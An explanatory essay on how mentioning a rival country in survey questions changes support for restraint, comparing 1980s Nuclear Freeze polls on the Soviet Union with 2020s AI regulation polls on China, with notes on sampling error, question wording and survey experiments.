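# How Naming a Rival Changes Poll Support for Nuclear and AI Restraint

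## Two proposals for restraint and the argument about a rival

In two periods, large majorities of Americans have told pollsters that they want to hold back a dangerous technology. The first was the early 1980s, when the Nuclear Freeze proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop adding to their nuclear arsenals. The second is the mid-2020s, when proposals for artificial intelligence range from safety standards to a ban on the most powerful systems. Restraint here means any policy that halts, slows or limits a technology. Opponents in both periods replied that restraint would help a rival, the Soviet Union in the 1980s and China now.

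### The Nuclear Freeze

The Freeze began with Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher who founded the Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies. In 1979, several American peace groups were promoting a nuclear weapons moratorium that would have bound only the United States. Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Forsberg urged them to make it bilateral and predicted that "the great majority of the American people" would then agree. Forsberg explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the proposal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people."

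Arms-control specialists use the term "unilateral restraint" for a policy that binds one's own country whatever the rival does. Mutual restraint binds the rival as well. After Forsberg changed her proposal from unilateral to mutual restraint, the campaign could tell anyone worried about Moscow that the Soviets would have to stop too.

In April 1980, Forsberg and three peace groups published the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race," which proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft whose main purpose was to deliver them. According to *Calling to Halt*, the "Call" put the two countries' combined arsenals at more than 50,000 nuclear weapons, with 20,000 more planned. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* explains that the proposal would have ended the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons, the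 assembly of warheads, and the testing and production of missiles to carry them. Each side could still have repaired its existing weapons or replaced them like for like, and reductions would have been negotiated later. Because a freeze would have left both arsenals roughly as they were, much of the debate was about which side was ahead.

In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a nuclear freeze, and Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in Congress. A disarmament rally in New York on June 12 drew between 750,000 and a million people. In the fall, voters in nine of the ten states with a freeze measure on the ballot approved it. An AP/NBC poll in April 1982 found 74 percent in favor and 18 percent opposed, according to the National Academies. Five polls in 1983 averaged 72 percent in favor and 20 percent opposed, and Wittner reports almost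 the same result for six polls from 1982. The AP/NBC figure is for a bilateral, verifiable freeze, so respondents could say yes without deciding whether the Soviets would really join or whether anyone could check.

### Reagan's "margin of superiority"

President Ronald Reagan, who had begun a large nuclear buildup, gave the administration's main reply at a news conference on March 31, 1982. A reporter asked why the United States should not seek an immediate freeze and then reductions. Reagan answered that "on balance, the Soviet Union does have a definite margin of superiority," and that a freeze would be disadvantageous and even dangerous (Reagan Library, 1982).

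Reagan argued that a freeze at current levels would keep the United States in second place and remove any Soviet motive to bargain, because a country that is ahead gains little by agreeing to come down. He gave the example of Europe, where the Soviets had 300 intermediate-range missiles with 900 warheads. He said the Soviets had shown no interest in reducing them until the European allies asked for American missiles to match. In remarks on April 5, he called the Soviet missiles "the greatest proof of a superiority" (Reagan Library, 1982).

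Within a day of the claim, Richard Burt of the State Department said on television that the president had really meant that the Soviets "have the momentum," according to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*. The Texas Observer pointed to the Defense Department's own annual report for fiscal 1982, which described the two countries as "roughly equal in strategic nuclear power." Lowenthal and Freedman (1982), in *Nuclear Freeze*, a brief for Congress, concluded that direct comparison was difficult because the two forces were so different. The United States had more warheads and more accurate land-based missiles, while the Soviet Union had more launchers, heavier payloads, more total explosive power and a more recently modernized force.

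A specific fear lay behind the numbers, which Reagan called a "window of vulnerability." In the usual version of the argument, Soviet missiles could destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. The president would then have only bombers and submarines, whose weapons were not accurate enough to hit hardened military targets. He could retaliate only against cities, and the Soviets would then destroy American cities. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, a later study of Soviet archival documents, found that American estimates had greatly overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and that the Soviet force could not have carried out a successful first strike. This is strong evidence against Reagan's claim about strategic weapons, though nobody on either side of the public debate had it in 1982. It does not affect his claim about Europe, where the Soviets did have an advantage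 in intermediate-range missiles.

Critics of the Freeze also had arguments that did not depend on the Soviets already being ahead. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) counted at least nineteen new or upgraded Soviet strategic missiles since 1971, compared with three American ones. Other critics, whose case the National Academies set out, noted that the Soviets could still improve their air defenses and submarine-hunting under a freeze on nuclear weapons, so American bombers and submarines might grow more vulnerable each year even though the agreement looked equal on paper. Freeze supporters answered that no foreseeable defense could prevent devastating retaliation, since each side had many times the weapons it needed to destroy the other.

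President Reagan endorsed a competing freeze resolution from Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner, under which the two countries would first reduce their nuclear forces to equal levels and then freeze them. In early April 1982 it had 61 Senate sponsors, compared with 20 for the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution. On August 5 the House chose the reductions-first version by 204 votes to 202. Someone who favored "a freeze" that year could therefore have sided with Reagan rather than Kennedy.

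People also disagreed about verification, or how each side could check that the other was keeping an agreement. Lowenthal and Freedman noted that satellites and other remote sensors could watch for deployment and full missile tests, but that work inside factories and tests of single components were much harder to see. Inspectors on the ground might have helped, but the Soviet Union had often refused them. The administration argued that the United States, as an open society, would keep a freeze while the Soviets might not. Steven Baker, an arms-control specialist interviewed by the Texas Observer, thought that a secret stockpile of warheads could be "a loophole big enough to drive a nuclear war through." Supporters replied that a complete halt is easier to police than a quota, because any new production is a violation. They added that a few hidden warheads would matter little beside the 20,000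 to 30,000 that each side already had. The worry about cheating is separate from the worry about superiority, because a country can be level with its rival and still fear deception.

### What restraint means in AI polls

No single AI proposal has the standing that the Freeze had in 1982, so pollsters ask about a range of policies of widely varying severity. Safety standards are rules that developers must follow while they continue building. Required testing means a company has to show that a system is safe before releasing it, as drug makers do with a new medicine. Pollsters also ask about slowing development in general. A pause would stop work on advanced systems for a period, or until someone shows that they are safe. The most severe option is a ban on superintelligence, AI that would surpass humans at nearly every intellectual task.

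Support is high for most of these. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, nearly three-quarters of American adults favored slow, heavily regulated development. The institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that about as many wanted testing like that for pharmaceuticals, 64 percent wanted an immediate pause until developers could prove the technology safe, and only 5 percent wanted development "as quickly as possible." In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to pause AI development until guardrails exist and to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported a poll in which more than two-thirds of voters agreed with the bill.

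These figures measure different things, because the result of any test of "support for AI restraint" depends partly on which restraint the pollster chose. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and preferred standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21. A person may well approve of a pause when asked about it alone and still pick something milder when it is on offer.

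As American pollsters describe them, most of these policies also differ from the Freeze because they are unilateral restraints, which the United States would impose on its own companies. An opponent of an American AI law need only point out that it does not apply in China, whereas an opponent of the Freeze had to argue that the Soviets were ahead or would cheat.

### The China argument

The argument predates the current generation of AI. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies," according to the AI Now Institute's history of the argument. Technology companies and their lobbyists later used the same reasoning against antitrust and privacy bills. By 2025 it had become an argument against AI regulation in general. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples from that year. Vice President JD Vance warned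 in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, and that authoritarian governments had used AI to strengthen their militaries and surveillance. OpenAI's submission to the US government described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030." Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

Officials have since made the argument about a rival more bluntly. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar," said in June 2026 that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). On September 13, President Donald Trump said that the United States was ahead and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026).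 Trump conceded that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics, and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks.

The argument is that the American lead is small, that rules slow American developers, that China will not slow down to match, and that whoever is in front will gain lasting military and economic power. Much of its force comes from the first claim. If Sacks's estimate is right and China keeps its pace, a one-year American pause would use up more than the whole lead. Congress also has no direct power over Chinese laboratories.

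Abiri disputes the later steps. In Abiri's account, AI capabilities spread so fast that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so it makes little sense to give up lasting safeguards for such a brief advantage. Abiri also doubts that good regulation slows innovation much. This part of the case is weaker because, as Abiri acknowledges, much of the research concerns environmental rules, and AI may be different. Abiri's last objection is that, without oversight, companies may build tools for cyberattacks or biological weapons that adversaries then obtain. An analysis summarized in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says (2026)* goes further, arguing that China's progress is so closely tied to the pace of American work that slowing American work would also slow China's. The AI Now Institute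 adds that China has regulations of its own, although the institute's examples concern privacy and antitrust rather than the safety of advanced AI.

Sacks and Abiri roughly agree that the lead is short. Sacks concludes that none of it should be wasted, while Abiri thinks it isn't worth giving up much to keep. They disagree about whether being a few months ahead at some critical point would decide anything, and knowing the size of the gap or how fast it is changing can't settle that.

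Some of the companies have changed their position. The day before Trump's remarks, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as supporters of a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's 2025 warning therefore does not reliably show what its chief executive was saying in late 2026.

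Reagan opposed restraint because the rival was ahead, while Trump opposes it because the United States is ahead. The two positions are compatible because a mutual freeze preserves the existing gap, whereas a unilateral slowdown lets the other side close it. By Reagan's reasoning, a mutual halt to AI development would therefore favor the United States today, if both sides could verify it. Trump has shown no interest in a mutual halt either, and told the United Nations in September 2026 that the administration rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI.

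### Samples and margins of error

In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from the population. Pew Research Center (2026) recruits its American Trends Panel this way and used it for a June 2026 survey on AI competition with China. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. Pollsters correct for the ways volunteers differ from everyone else by weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily than others. For its May 2026 poll with YouGov, CBS News (2026) weighted 2,064 adults by gender, age, race, education and 2024 vote. Weighting cannot fix an imbalance in a trait that nobody measured, such as an unusual interest in technology.

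The margin of error is the range within which a result would usually fall if chance in drawing the sample were the only source of error, so it does not cover the effect of a question's wording. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a particular answer, the conventional 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is largest when opinion splits evenly. With the 1,007 likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), the formula gives about 3.1 points. The institute states 4.2, most likely because weighting makes a sample less precise than its size suggests. A comparison between two separate polls is subject to the error in both, so two samples of that size could differ by four points or more by chance. For an opt-in panel, the margin is only a rough guide because the formula assumes a random sample.

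That effect can be far larger than any of these margins. The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982) reported a 1982 New York Times/CBS poll in which 72 percent of Americans supported a freeze, but only 30 percent would have supported one that gave the Soviets an advantage. Majorities for AI restraint are now about as large as the Freeze's was. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 71 percent of Americans said so in May 2026. Do as many people still support restraint once a pollster mentions the rival?

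## How a survey question can bring in a rival

People's answers depend on how the pollster introduces the rival. A pollster can ask people to assume that China will get ahead, quote someone who fears it will, or make them choose between safety and winning. The resulting percentages measure different things. The rival clause is the wording that introduces the competing country. A baseline question covers the same policy without that clause, for example: "Do you support or oppose a law that would stop American companies from building more powerful AI systems for one year?"

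### Five forms of the rival clause

These sample wordings are illustrations, and all concern that one-year pause.

| Form | Sample wording | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stipulated condition | "Would you support or oppose the pause if it meant that China took the lead in AI?" | Whether a person would accept a cost, supposing it were certain |
| Counterargument | "Supporters say the pause would give researchers time to make AI safe. Opponents say China could use the time to take the lead. Do you support or oppose it?" | Whether a person supports the pause after hearing an objection that he or she is free to reject |
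| Forced choice | "Which is more important to you: pausing AI until it is safer, or staying ahead of China?" | Which goal ranks higher, including for people who want both |
| Follow-up challenge | To supporters only: "Would you still support the pause if China did not pause?" | How firmly existing supporters hold their view |
| Background information | "American AI systems are several months ahead of Chinese ones. Do you support or oppose the pause?" | Opinion among people who all have the same fact fresh in mind |

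Pollsters used all five in the 1980s to ask about the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars," the program President Reagan launched in March 1983 to develop a defense against nuclear missiles. *Public Attitudes Towards Active Defense* (Graham, 1986) reviews 46 national polls on the subject from May 1981 to November 1985 and prints their wording. Because Star Wars was a proposal to build something, mentioning a Soviet threat would usually raise support for it, whereas mentioning a threat usually lowers support for restraint.

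In July 1985 the polling firm DMI used a stipulated condition, asking how people would react if they learned that the Soviet Union was conducting advanced research on a similar system. Sixty-four percent said they would be more likely to support American research, 5 percent said less likely, and 30 percent said it would make no difference. In the same poll, 67 percent already called such research a good idea, so the 64 percent must include people who already favored it. Respondents can also ignore a stipulated condition without the pollster knowing. Someone who thinks China could never catch up in a year, for example, may answer the sample question as if the condition were not there.

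A survey question can name a rival in a counterargument, which respondents are free to disagree with. In July 1984, Roper told respondents that many people liked a space-based defense because it would give the United States an advantage over the Russians, and that many others thought it would escalate the arms race. Fifty-four percent wanted to build it and 34 percent did not. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) asked about working with other countries to set shared safety standards. It told respondents that opponents say such agreements could slow American progress while "adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions." Respondents supported the idea by 55 percent to 26. Without a version of the question that leaves China out, this result can't show how much the argument reduced support.

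Forced-choice questions can hide people who want both options. In November 1985, CBS and the New York Times asked what the United States should do if it had only two options. Fifty-three percent chose to negotiate missile reductions and give up Star Wars, and 33 percent chose to develop Star Wars and give up negotiations. Reagan's position was to keep the program and negotiate. In Los Angeles Times polling that month, 58 percent wanted to develop Star Wars and 61 percent favored an agreement to outlaw all military weapons in space, so apparently at least about a fifth of the public wanted both.

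When a poll challenges respondents with a follow-up question, the reader has to check who was asked it. In July 1985, 41 percent of respondents to an ABC/Washington Post poll approved of developing the weapons. The pollsters then asked only those people whether they would still be in favor if the United States had to violate or abandon the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defenses. Sixty-three percent said yes, which is only 26 percent of the whole sample. A follow-up put only to supporters can reduce the level of support but can't raise it. Some people who oppose an American pause might support one if China joined, but a pollster who questions only supporters won't find them.

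Accurate background information can still bias answers to a survey question. In May 1985 the polling firm Sindlinger told people that the Soviet Union had 1,398 land-based missiles that could reach the United States, while the United States had 1,030 that could reach the Soviet Union. It then asked what would make them most secure. Forty-eight percent said yes to a freeze at present levels and 49 percent said no. Sindlinger left out submarines and bombers, which gave the United States a lead in warheads. The result is not directly comparable with the 72 percent who favored a freeze in 1983, because a person may favor a freeze without thinking it would make them most secure.

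### A simple model of the choice

A small calculation helps to show why the forms have different effects. It is an illustration, and nobody has estimated these numbers from a poll. Count carrying on without restraint as zero. Let *G* be what a person thinks the country gains if both sides hold back, *L* what it loses if only its own side does, and *q* the chance that the rival complies. The person supports restraint if

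*qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*, which is the same as *q* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 30, the threshold is 30/40, or 0.75. Someone who thinks the rival has an 80 percent chance of complying expects a gain of 8 and a loss of 6, so they support restraint. At 70 percent, the expected gain is 7 and the expected loss is 9, so the same person opposes it.

If the pollster tells people to assume that the rival will cheat, *q* becomes 0 whatever they believed before. The expected result is then a loss of 30, and nobody with a positive *L* should still support restraint. If many people still do, either they did not accept the assumption or they think restraint is worthwhile even if only their own country practices it. Someone who believes that advanced AI endangers whichever country builds it could reasonably hold the second view, because their *L* may be zero or negative.

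An argument that the rival might cheat only lowers *q*. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would change the person's answer, but a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 would not, so the number of people who switch depends on how many were already close to their threshold. An argument could make nearly everyone slightly more doubtful without changing the poll result much.

A clause about the rival gaining an advantage raises *L*. If *L* doubles to 60, the threshold rises to 60/70, or about 0.86, so even the person who was 80 percent confident now says no. A freeze that both sides keep but that leaves the Soviets ahead would lower *G* instead. Halving *G* to 5, with *L* still at 30, gives the same threshold of about 0.86.

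The model can also include the alternative that the pollster offers. If that alternative is worth *A* rather than zero, the person supports restraint only when *q* > (*L* + *A*)/(*G* + *L*). With *A* = 4, the threshold is 0.85. So a pollster can lower support for restraint by describing a more attractive alternative, without mentioning the rival.

People do not do this arithmetic when they answer a poll, and the clauses in real survey questions usually change more than one quantity. For example, "even if China gets ahead" raises *L*, but it also suggests that China would not hold back, which lowers *q*.

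### When only the alternative changes

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, support for banning local data centers changed with the alternative offered, though neither alternative involved a foreign country. When the alternative was to allow data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose the ban and 21 percent chose to allow them. When the alternative included safeguards, 38 percent chose the ban and 47 percent chose to allow them. The survey used identical wording for the ban both times. The safeguards covered safety, security, transparency and extreme risks, but also job protections such as worker retraining, so the 19-point drop can't be attributed to AI safety rules alone.

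The alternative offered affected support for the institute's ban on more powerful AI systems even more. Only 21 percent preferred the ban to mandatory standards, but 63 percent chose nearly the same ban over no regulation, a difference of 42 points. A campaigner could truthfully cite either figure as support for a ban.

When a question leaves out the alternative, respondents have to imagine one, so the question still isn't neutral. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that 61 percent of 1,320 adult citizens opposed a local data center in a survey that began in mid-June 2026. That is close to the 57 percent who chose a ban over unregulated data centers, and far from 38 percent. Perhaps people who hear nothing about rules picture a data center without any. The two surveys sampled different populations and asked different questions, so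 this is only a plausible reading.

The AI Policy Institute also asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 percent for national-security testing to 78 percent for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. The institute takes this as evidence that support persists across wordings. The results are good evidence that the majority does not depend on a single phrasing, but the questions also describe different policies, so the 19-point range reflects both the wording and real differences in what people want.

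The range provides little evidence about rivals. Of the five forced-choice questions in the set, only one mentions foreign competitors. In it, the AI Policy Institute told respondents that some leaders wanted to help American companies innovate and stay ahead of foreign competitors, while some officials worried about security risks. Sixty-nine percent then preferred a focus on safety review and 19 percent a focus on "AI opportunity." Neither option mentioned who would be ahead as a result, so people could choose safety review without accepting that another country would overtake the United States. Any objections in the other forced choices are mostly about red tape, slower innovation or companies knowing the technology best.

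### Star Wars and the limits of comparing polls

Polls on Star Wars varied even more. In April 1983, within weeks of Reagan's announcement, Harris asked about "spending billions of dollars" on a laser and particle-beam defense in space, and 36 percent were in favor. ABC and the Washington Post asked about developing "such defensive weapons" and found 54 percent in favor. CBS and the New York Times gave a short argument on each side, then asked whether the country should try to develop the system, and 67 percent said it should. None of the three questions mentioned a Soviet response. Graham concluded that people supported Star Wars when the question emphasized defense and rejected it when the question emphasized cost or nuclear weapons.

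Comparisons within one poll are more informative because the same people answer at the same time. In September 1984, 80 percent told the polling firm Abt that they would support an attempt to build a defense against nuclear missiles and bombers. Support was 57 percent for a system that would stop 90 percent of those weapons without using nuclear explosives, and 44 percent for one that would stop the same share with nuclear explosives. The explosives probably caused the 13-point difference, since nothing else in the description changed.

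Graham's collection also has four 1985 results on the conflict between Star Wars and the ABM Treaty. Sindlinger asked in May whether people would favor Star Wars even if the United States had to renegotiate or withdraw from its agreements, and 69 percent said yes. After the ABC/Washington Post follow-up in July, 26 percent of the sample remained in favor. In September, the firm Marttila & Kiley first explained why supporters thought the treaty made the world safer. Thirty-seven percent then chose Star Wars and 48 percent the treaty. Two months later, 65 percent told the Los Angeles Times that research should go ahead even if it violated the treaty. The pollsters differed in whom they asked, whether they meant research or development, and how they described the treaty, so no single result should be taken as the true level of support.

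Opinion also changed during 1985. ABC and the Washington Post asked the same question, word for word, in July, October and November, and approval rose from 41 percent to 48 and then 55. A researcher comparing a July poll that mentioned the Soviets with a November poll that did not could mistake this 14-point rise for an effect of the wording.

### Beliefs that change along with the clause

A split-sample experiment removes the problem of timing. The pollster randomly gives half the sample the baseline question and the other half the version with the rival clause. Any difference between the halves then comes from the wording, "plus some random noise," as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* puts it. It is harder to tell which part of the wording made the difference, or what people took it to mean.

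According to *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018), the two versions of a question should change only the belief the researcher is studying, not respondents' other beliefs about the situation. In the paper's notation, *B*(*Z* = 1) = *B*(*Z* = 0) for every respondent, where *Z* is the version the person read and *B* is the person's background beliefs. Random assignment does not guarantee this, because two groups that were alike before they read the question may draw different conclusions from what they read.

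Dafoe and colleagues told 3,080 Americans about an unnamed country that would soon have a nuclear bomb, and randomly described it as either a democracy or not a democracy. They then asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, including its region, religion, wealth and trade with the United States. In the simplest version of the experiment, the label changed the average answer on all ten features. People who read "a democracy" were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly Christian country allied with the United States. If they were also less willing to attack it, those other traits might have been part of the reason.

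The researchers tried three remedies. Asking people to think of the situation in general terms did not help. Adding details about trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences on those subjects and closely related ones, but not on others. The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided whether a country stayed democratic. A gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy, who either survived, or died and the army took over. In every version of this study, people were less willing to attack a democracy, so the main conclusion held. Unwanted inferences don't necessarily overturn a result, but a researcher can't know that without checking.

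In a related experiment, American respondents who read that China had shot down a US military plane saw more hostile intent than those who read only about the dispute. When the story instead described a collision or near miss, the two groups judged Chinese intentions about the same.

Someone who reads "even if China gets ahead" may similarly infer that China refused to join the pause, that the pause dragged on, or that American companies went bankrupt. A pollster could test for this by asking both halves of the sample about something the clause should not affect, such as how strong Chinese AI was before the pause began. The pollster might also use a chance event to vary China's prospects, telling some respondents that a fire destroyed a Chinese computing center and others that the fire went out quickly. This would imply nothing about China's intentions, but respondents would be judging an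 unusual situation, and their answers might not carry over to an ordinary AI race.

If a researcher wants to learn how voters react when a politician says that China will get ahead, the extra inferences belong in the result, because voters would draw them in a campaign too. They become a problem when the researcher concludes that people abandoned restraint specifically because of the lost lead.

### Guessing, one-sided arguments and question order

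Respondents might also guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. The evidence suggests that this effect is usually small, though the worry seems reasonable for a poll by an advocacy group. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 people and randomly told some of them the hypothesis in advance. Telling people the hypothesis did not consistently change the size of the experimental effects. A sizable share of those who were told could not pick the hypothesis from a list a few minutes later.

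The exception came when Mummolo and Peterson offered an extra 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. The bonus increased the effect in one experiment by 14 points among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, but had no effect in samples from a commercial survey company. Under Mummolo and Peterson's most pessimistic assumptions, demand effects would inflate an ordinary result by two or three points. That would matter if a rival clause moved support by four points, but it could not explain a 20-point drop.

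This reassurance applies best to split samples, in which each person sees one version and does not know what the others read. A follow-up challenge shows the same person both versions. Some people may take "would you still support it?" as a hint that they should reconsider, while others may stick to their first answer to look consistent. The result alone does not show which pressure was stronger.

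An argument also tends to do better in a survey when nobody answers it. The political scientists Chong and Druckman (2010) tested sequences of competing messages on subjects that included anti-terrorism legislation. They found that opposing messages tend to cancel out when people hear them together, but that most people give more weight to the latest one when days or weeks separate them. Conditions are therefore close to ideal for persuasion when a respondent reads only that a pause would help China and answers seconds later, without hearing the reply that supporters would make in a real campaign.

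Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared three national survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same subjects at about the same time. Information in the surveys increased people's knowledge and changed their attitudes. The two real announcements had a detectable effect only among people who had encountered the information. A rival clause reaches every respondent in its half of the sample, but many voters may never hear a politician make the argument. Those who do may hear it for months from leaders they trust, which a single survey sentence can't reproduce.

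Fox News warned readers of a poll on AI regulation that earlier questions can also influence later answers. The published AI Policy Institute questionnaire lists statements about losing control of AI, then questions on export controls against China, theft by foreign governments and "America's enemies", and shortly afterwards the choice between safety standards and no regulation. The institute describes its ordering as neutral, and the earlier items might push people in either direction. Pollsters usually address this by randomizing the order. Dafoe and colleagues did so for the questions after their scenario and found no relevant effect of order.

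### How large a gap has to be

Suppose a pollster asks the baseline question of 500 people and the version with a rival clause of another 500. Support is 64 percent in the first group and 55 percent in the second. The 95 percent margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36/500 + 0.55 × 0.45/500) ≈ 0.061.

The gap is 9 points, and the true effect could be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points, so the clause very probably reduced support.

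Weighting would widen that margin from 6 points to about 8 if it added about a third, as in the AI Policy Institute's survey. Results for one party are even less precise. If Republicans make up a third of the sample, each half contains only about 167 of them, and the margin on a gap like this one is more than 10 points even without weighting. A poll of 1,000 people might therefore show that a rival clause matters overall, but not whether a 9-point drop among Republicans was real. The pollster would need four times as many people to halve the original margin.

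## Freeze polls that added Soviet advantage or Soviet cheating

In a CBS News/New York Times poll that the Christian Science Monitor reported on June 14, 1982, support for a freeze fell from 72 percent to 30 percent when the question stipulated that it would give the Soviets an advantage.

A year later, Gallup instead asked people about a freeze defined as verifiable, and also asked whether they thought the Soviet Union would allow inspections. The National Association of Evangelicals had commissioned the survey because it had no data on what evangelicals thought about nuclear weapons, according to Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1983).

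| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/New York Times, May 1982 | National, by telephone | A freeze on both arsenals at present levels | 72% support |
| Same | Same | A freeze that would allow the Soviets an advantage in nuclear strength | 30% support |
| Gallup, May 1983 | 1,540 adults, in person | A US-Soviet agreement for an "immediate, verifiable freeze" on testing, production and deployment | Evangelicals: 60% favor, 18% oppose. Others: 75% favor, 16% oppose |
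| Same | Same | Whether the Soviets would agree to on-site inspection | 76% of evangelicals say no, as does a similar share of the public |
| Same | Same | Whether the arms build-up or US inferiority is the greater risk of war | Build-up: 19% of evangelicals, 31% of others. Inferiority: more than half of evangelicals |

Words in quotation marks are the pollsters' own, and the rest are paraphrases. The paraphrasing matters most for the 30 percent figure, because small changes in the wording of that clause could change its meaning.

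### What a Soviet advantage did to support

The archive record for the CBS News/New York Times surveys lists the freeze questions in the May 1982 file. Interviewers dialed random numbers across the contiguous United States and spoke to one person in each household, so this was a probability sample of people with telephones. Chance might explain a few points of the 42-point gap between 72 and 30 percent, but it can't explain the whole gap.

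If the same people answered both questions, at least 58 percent of the freeze's supporters stopped supporting it when the question added a Soviet advantage. The Monitor did not separate people who then opposed the freeze from those who had no opinion, but opponents were a majority unless at least 20 percent of the sample had no opinion. In Gallup's survey a year later, about 11 percent of all adults had no opinion on the freeze. At that rate, 59 percent of the CBS/Times sample would have opposed a freeze that favored the Soviets, so the condition probably turned a majority against it.

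Some of the 30 percent who still said yes may have agreed with Senator Hatfield, who called nuclear superiority "a meaningless term in the age of multiple overkill." He said this in a U.S. News & World Report interview, which the Congressional Research Service reprinted in its 1982 information pack, *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement*. Other respondents may have ignored the condition.

The wording also left open how the advantage would arise. President Reagan argued that the Soviets were already ahead and a freeze would keep them there. Richard Burt of the State Department made the same argument about Europe in a companion interview, counting 600 Soviet intermediate-range missiles with 1,200 warheads and no equivalent American systems. The Soviets could also have started level and pulled ahead later in air defenses and submarine-hunting, which a freeze would not restrict, or they could have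 gained an advantage by cheating. Respondents who heard only that a freeze would "allow" an advantage could have had any of these in mind, so part of the 42-point drop may reflect a fear of cheating.

The question, as the Monitor reported it, also omitted what would happen without a freeze. If the Soviets were building faster, as the administration believed, a freeze could leave them ahead but the United States still better off than in an unrestrained race. Hatfield made this point when the interviewer suggested that the Freeze would undermine American defenses, saying "don't forget we also halt the Soviet buildup." A respondent who heard only that the freeze would allow a Soviet advantage might reasonably have assumed that the Soviets would have no advantage without it.

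This may help explain why so many people supported the baseline freeze when many already worried about Soviet strength. According to the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations' *1982 Chicago Council Survey*, the public grew steadily more anxious about the military balance between 1974 and 1981. Some of those anxious people must have been among the 72 percent. Some may have seen the freeze as a way to stop the Soviets from pulling further ahead. Others may not have thought about the balance until the pollster mentioned it, and they would have been open to Reagan's argument once they heard it. The poll can't show how large either group was.

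The U.S. News interviewers described the nuclear balance in opposite ways to the two sides of the debate. They asked Hatfield about "the substantial Soviet advantage" in medium-range weapons in Europe, and asked Burt whether a freeze would leave the United States with "a big edge in strategic warheads." Each description had some basis in fact. A pollster could have tested support for a freeze that kept the American lead in strategic warheads, and the result would have been just as relevant as the 30 percent and probably much closer to 72 percent.

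### A verifiable freeze and the doubt that it would happen

Gallup interviewed 1,540 adults in 300 communities in mid-May 1983 and classed 17 percent as evangelicals, meaning people who said they were born again, believed the Bible to be God's inspired word and had urged others to believe in Jesus Christ. Of these roughly 260 evangelicals, 60 percent favored a freeze, with a margin of error of about six points. Among the other 1,280 or so respondents, 75 percent favored one, with a margin of between two and three points. Gallup interviewed people in clusters, which usually makes the true margins somewhat wider.

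Combining the two groups in proportion gives 72 percent support for the whole sample, the same as in the CBS/Times poll. The AP/NBC poll in April 1982 had found 74 percent support for a bilateral, verifiable freeze. The CBS/Times baseline, as the Monitor reported it, did not mention verification. The word "verifiable" therefore seems to have made little difference, although the two figures come from separate polls. Perhaps people assumed that an arms agreement would include some means of checking.

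The 15-point gap between evangelicals and everyone else is mostly because fewer evangelicals had an opinion. Twenty-two percent of evangelicals had none, compared with 9 percent of the rest. Christianity Today calculated that 77 percent of evangelicals with an opinion favored the freeze. The same calculation for the others gives 82 percent, and the five-point difference is within the margin of error for groups of this size. Evangelicals were also about as likely as the general public to approve of Reagan's handling of nuclear arms (41 percent compared with 43 percent).

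The answers about the Soviet Union were much less hopeful. Seventy-six percent of evangelicals, and a similar share of the public, did not believe that the Soviets would agree to on-site inspection of their nuclear weapons. Since 60 percent of evangelicals favored a verifiable freeze, at least 36 percent must have favored it while doubting that the Soviets would permit inspections. That is at least three in five evangelical supporters. Among supporters in the rest of the public, the minimum was about two in three.

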